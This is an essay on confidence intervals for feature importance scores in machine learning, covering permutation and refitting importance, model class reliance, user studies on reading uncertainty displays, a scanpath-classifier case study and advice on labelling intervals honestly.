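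An interval that is too narrow can also lead someone to drop a feature too early. For example, a clinic might keep paying for a blood test only if it lowers the model's loss by at least 0.02. If the LOCO score over 15 refits is 0.010, with an uncorrected interval from 0.006 to 0.014, the clinic would drop the test. The Nadeau-Bengio correction would make the interval about three times as wide, from −0.002 to 0.022. That interval includes 0.02, so the clinic would need more data to decide.

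Even a correct interval can mislead users if it estimates a different quantity from the one their decision depends on. In scikit-learn's example on breast cancer data with strongly correlated features, every feature has low permutation importance because the forest can recover the information in a shuffled column from the others. Each score may be accurate, but a user who dropped every low-scoring feature would have none left. A negative score can also be due to chance even when its uncorrected interval excludes zero, as for the noise feature $x_4$ in mlr-org's refitting example. AutoGluon's advice that a model should predict better when trained without a feature that scores below zero may therefore not always hold.

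The same example shows that a corrected interval can still lead to a wrong conclusion. The feature $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$ but has no effect of its own. The corrected interval for its permutation importance runs from 0.069 to 0.122, and a Bonferroni correction widens it only to between 0.052 and 0.139, so both intervals exclude zero. The forest probably uses $x_2$ as a partial substitute for $x_1$, so the interval may be right about the learner, but a scientist who concluded from it that $x_2$ affects the outcome would be wrong.

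Handorf and colleagues show this problem on a larger scale. They simulated a search for ten true predictors among 1,000 census variables, selecting variables first by the forest's intervals and then by a test on held-out data. With yes-or-no outcomes, the two steps together selected 3.5 true predictors and 18.4 false ones on average. If every false variable had an importance of exactly zero and the 99.995% intervals were accurate, the first step alone would select only 0.025 false variables per study.

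Many of the false variables were strongly correlated with true ones, so undercoverage is not the only possible explanation. Handorf and colleagues still found 7.7 false variables after they stopped counting those with a correlation above 0.8 with a true predictor as errors. Some of the remaining ones could still have weaker correlations with a true predictor. The forest's importance for such variables really is positive, and the error is to read it as a direct association with the outcome. A lasso regression, which sets most coefficients to zero, found slightly more true predictors (3.8) and only 6.0 false ones. Handorf and colleagues ruled out forests for this purpose and used a version of the lasso to study aggressive prostate cancer in 76,186 men.

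Importance scores can also influence which model analysts choose. *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* warns of confirmation bias, since analysts may prefer the model whose scores match their expectations. A narrow interval around an expected score would make this bias easier to fall into.

### Model class reliance

No confidence interval answers the question of whether another model could predict equally well without relying on a feature. For this purpose, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed model class reliance, the range of a feature's importance over all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. The analyst chooses a class of models $\mathcal F$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\delta$. The range runs from the lowest to the highest importance $\phi_f$ in the set

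$$\mathcal S=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ R(f)\le R(f_{\text{ref}})+\delta\},$$

where $R$ is the expected loss. Fisher and colleagues measure importance as a ratio of losses, but the idea works for differences too.

Suppose that $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and $X_2$ has no effect on $Y$. The best linear model has an expected loss of 1. The table shows the permutation importance of each feature across all linear models with an expected loss of at most 1.05.

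| Feature | Best model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 2 | 0.55 | 4.35 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | −0.02 | 0.45 |

The model that averages the two features, $0.5X_1+0.5X_2$, has a loss of exactly 1.05 and relies on them almost equally, with importances of 0.55 and 0.45. These are population values, so more data would not narrow the ranges, whereas a confidence interval for the best model's importance would shrink towards a single point. Model class reliance also has no nominal coverage level, and its width depends on the tolerance the analyst chose.

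An auditor can use the range to see that every model within this tolerance relies on $X_1$ and that some do not rely on $X_2$. Fisher and colleagues applied the method to criminal records to study how much models that predict reoffending rely on sex and race. With real data, the ends of the range are estimates, and Fisher and colleagues derived bounds for the resulting error.

*But Are You Sure?* describes a related range, from the lowest to the highest importance among models that could plausibly be the best fit given the limited data. Its intervals come in three versions, of which the frequentist one has strong guarantees but tends to be the widest. Since the range reflects sampling uncertainty, it should narrow with more data, unlike model class reliance.

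### How people read the ranges

*FINCH* (2025) describes a tool that shows feature interactions with their uncertainty. All participants in its user study were experienced in machine learning and came to understand the uncertainty display, but there was confusion at first about which uncertainty it showed. One participant took it for the uncertainty of the model's prediction.

People also read more into importance scores than the scores contain. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports an online study in which 200 participants judged statements about four kinds of explanation, some about information in the explanation and others about information it left out. Feature importance was among the easiest to understand and among the easiest to misinterpret. The participants did not see intervals, but an interval invites the same kind of guessing if the report does not state what quantity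 it estimates.

Researchers have studied other kinds of uncertainty more closely. *Why not both?* (2023) studied uncertainty about predictions. Participants who saw explanations answered questions about the model's most important features better than those who saw only predictions, and no other condition improved their answers. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) studied features with noisy measurements, and compared showing the resulting uncertainty in the scores with moving the credit to more reliably measured features.

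*Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty* (2020) distinguishes error bars that show the uncertainty of an average from those that show the spread of individual outcomes, and the two charts look quite different. The distinction applies directly to importance charts, where scikit-learn's 0.050 is the spread of single shuffles and the corresponding standard error of the mean is 0.009. Readers cannot tell which of the two an unlabelled bar shows. None of these experiments varied the label or the coverage of an interval around an overall importance score, so there is little direct evidence on which wording works best.

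### Publishing or withholding an imperfect interval

The corrected interval's coverage is often too low, but Molnar and colleagues recommend it because the uncorrected interval did much worse in their simulations. If a report omits the interval, readers may treat the score as exact.

Burk and colleagues decided against offering SAGE intervals as statistical inference because the intervals' coverage is unclear. Readers will take a "95%" label as fact unless they know it is false. The xplainfi help page *SAGE* warns that the standard errors leave out the variation between models. But it calls them valid for inference about the importance of features to one trained model, which overstates what they cover, because they also leave out test-set noise.

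xplainfi does not apply this caution consistently, since it does offer the corrected interval for LOCO, whose coverage nobody has tested. A more consistent rule would be to publish an interval when simulations have measured its coverage, even if the coverage is imperfect, and to print those results next to it. Without such results, a package can still print the spread, as long as it doesn't attach a confidence level.

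### An interval checked before use

In *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, Mozaffari and Nadi (2026) tested their interval before relying on it. A scanpath is the sequence of points on which a person's eyes rest, and classifiers use summaries of scanpaths to predict, for example, whether a reader is a native speaker. They wanted to know which properties of the scanpath, such as the order of the points, a classifier needs.

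Their method resembles refitting without a feature. They destroy one property, for example by shuffling the order of the points, train the classifier again, and record how much the AUC falls. They repeat this with six random versions of the altered data and average the results. The interval comes from a bootstrap over participants:

1. Draw participants with replacement.
2. Train the classifier again on the original data of these participants, and again on one randomly chosen altered version.
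3. Record both AUCs, $a_{\text{obs}}$ and $a_\tau$.
4. Repeat 60 times and estimate the variance of the score.

A simpler bootstrap would resample the existing predictions without retraining, but it would leave out training noise. The version with retraining has the opposite problem: each draw uses one altered version, whereas the score averages six. Mozaffari and Nadi correct for this with

$$\hat V=\text{Var}(a_{\text{obs}})+\left[\text{Var}(a_\tau)-\hat v_e\right]+\frac{\hat v_e}{6}-2\,\text{Cov}(a_{\text{obs}},a_\tau),$$

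where $\hat v_e$ is the variance between altered versions. They define the target as the average score over data sets of the same size and design, which is a form of learner importance, and point out that a study with more participants would have a different target.

They then simulated 480 data sets, with sample sizes similar to those of their smaller real problems. Of 2,560 intervals at the 95% level, 2,553 contained the target, a coverage of 99.7%. At the size of their largest real problems, 322 participants, 516 of 520 intervals did. Each setting had only 40 data sets, but the pooled results leave little doubt that the intervals are too wide. Their standard errors are typically 1.8 times as large as they should be, which lowers power. With a true fall in AUC of about 0.12, the interval excluded zero in 35% of data sets in one setting and 8% in another.

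On real data, Mozaffari and Nadi treat an interval that contains zero as inconclusive, and call an effect negligible only if the whole interval lies within 0.05 of zero. Of 565 intervals, 95 excluded zero. They kept 80 of these that also held up when they computed the AUC another way, divided the data into folds in 20 different ways, and used longer runs. Of those 80, 45 also held up with a different learner.

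Mozaffari and Nadi also give an example in which no interval could show what a classifier had learned. The classifier separated programmers who had answered a question about a piece of code correctly from those who had not, with an AUC of 0.72. Most of the wrong answers were about one of the two programs, whose code had a different shape on the screen from the other's. When Mozaffari and Nadi shuffled the answers within each program, the AUC was still 0.71 on average, so the classifier had learned to recognise the program.

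### What to write beside a range

A careful report names the target, the kinds of noise in the range and the evidence on coverage. For a random forest with 15 refits on 63.2% of the rows each, a caption could read:

> Each score is the average permutation importance of forests trained on 632 rows. The intervals approximately account for variation from the choice of training and test rows. In simulations with forests, 86% to 91% of such 95% intervals contained the true average.

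When nobody has measured the coverage, a description of the calculation is more honest than a confidence level.

| How the software computed the range | Plainer label |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation between shuffles | Variation between shuffles of the same test rows |
| Standard error over feature orders | Remaining computation error |
| Quantiles over refits | Range of scores over 15 refits |
| Test rows, with one model | Approximate test-set uncertainty for this model |

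One successful example does not show that a method's intervals have the coverage they claim. *Confidence Intervals and Statistical Inference*, a tutorial for the Python package FDFI, recovers the three useful features out of ten in a section on feature selection "with Statistical Guarantees". If the true scores are the squared coefficients (4, 2.25 and 0.25), all three intervals contain them. But the tutorial uses a single simulated data set and a model that is known exactly. If the intervals were independent and had only 80% coverage, all three would still contain the true scores about half the time.

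The label should also match the settings the software used. The same tutorial compares standard errors with and without a minimum value. A minimum can only make a standard error larger, yet the tutorial reports 0.0410 for the weakest useful feature under "No Floor" and 0.0353 with a fixed minimum. The "No Floor" column probably includes a minimum from another default setting.

Corrections for multiple comparisons can cause a similar mismatch. In xplainfi, Bonferroni's method widens the intervals, but Holm's method and corrections for the false discovery rate change only the p-values. In one analysis by mlr-org, the useless feature $x_2$ has a 95% interval for conditional importance from 0.0003 to 0.0104 and a p-value of 0.036. Holm's method would raise the p-value to 0.072 without changing the interval, so the same row would show a nonsignificant result beside an interval that excludes zero.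 The caption would need to explain that only the p-value is corrected for multiple comparisons.
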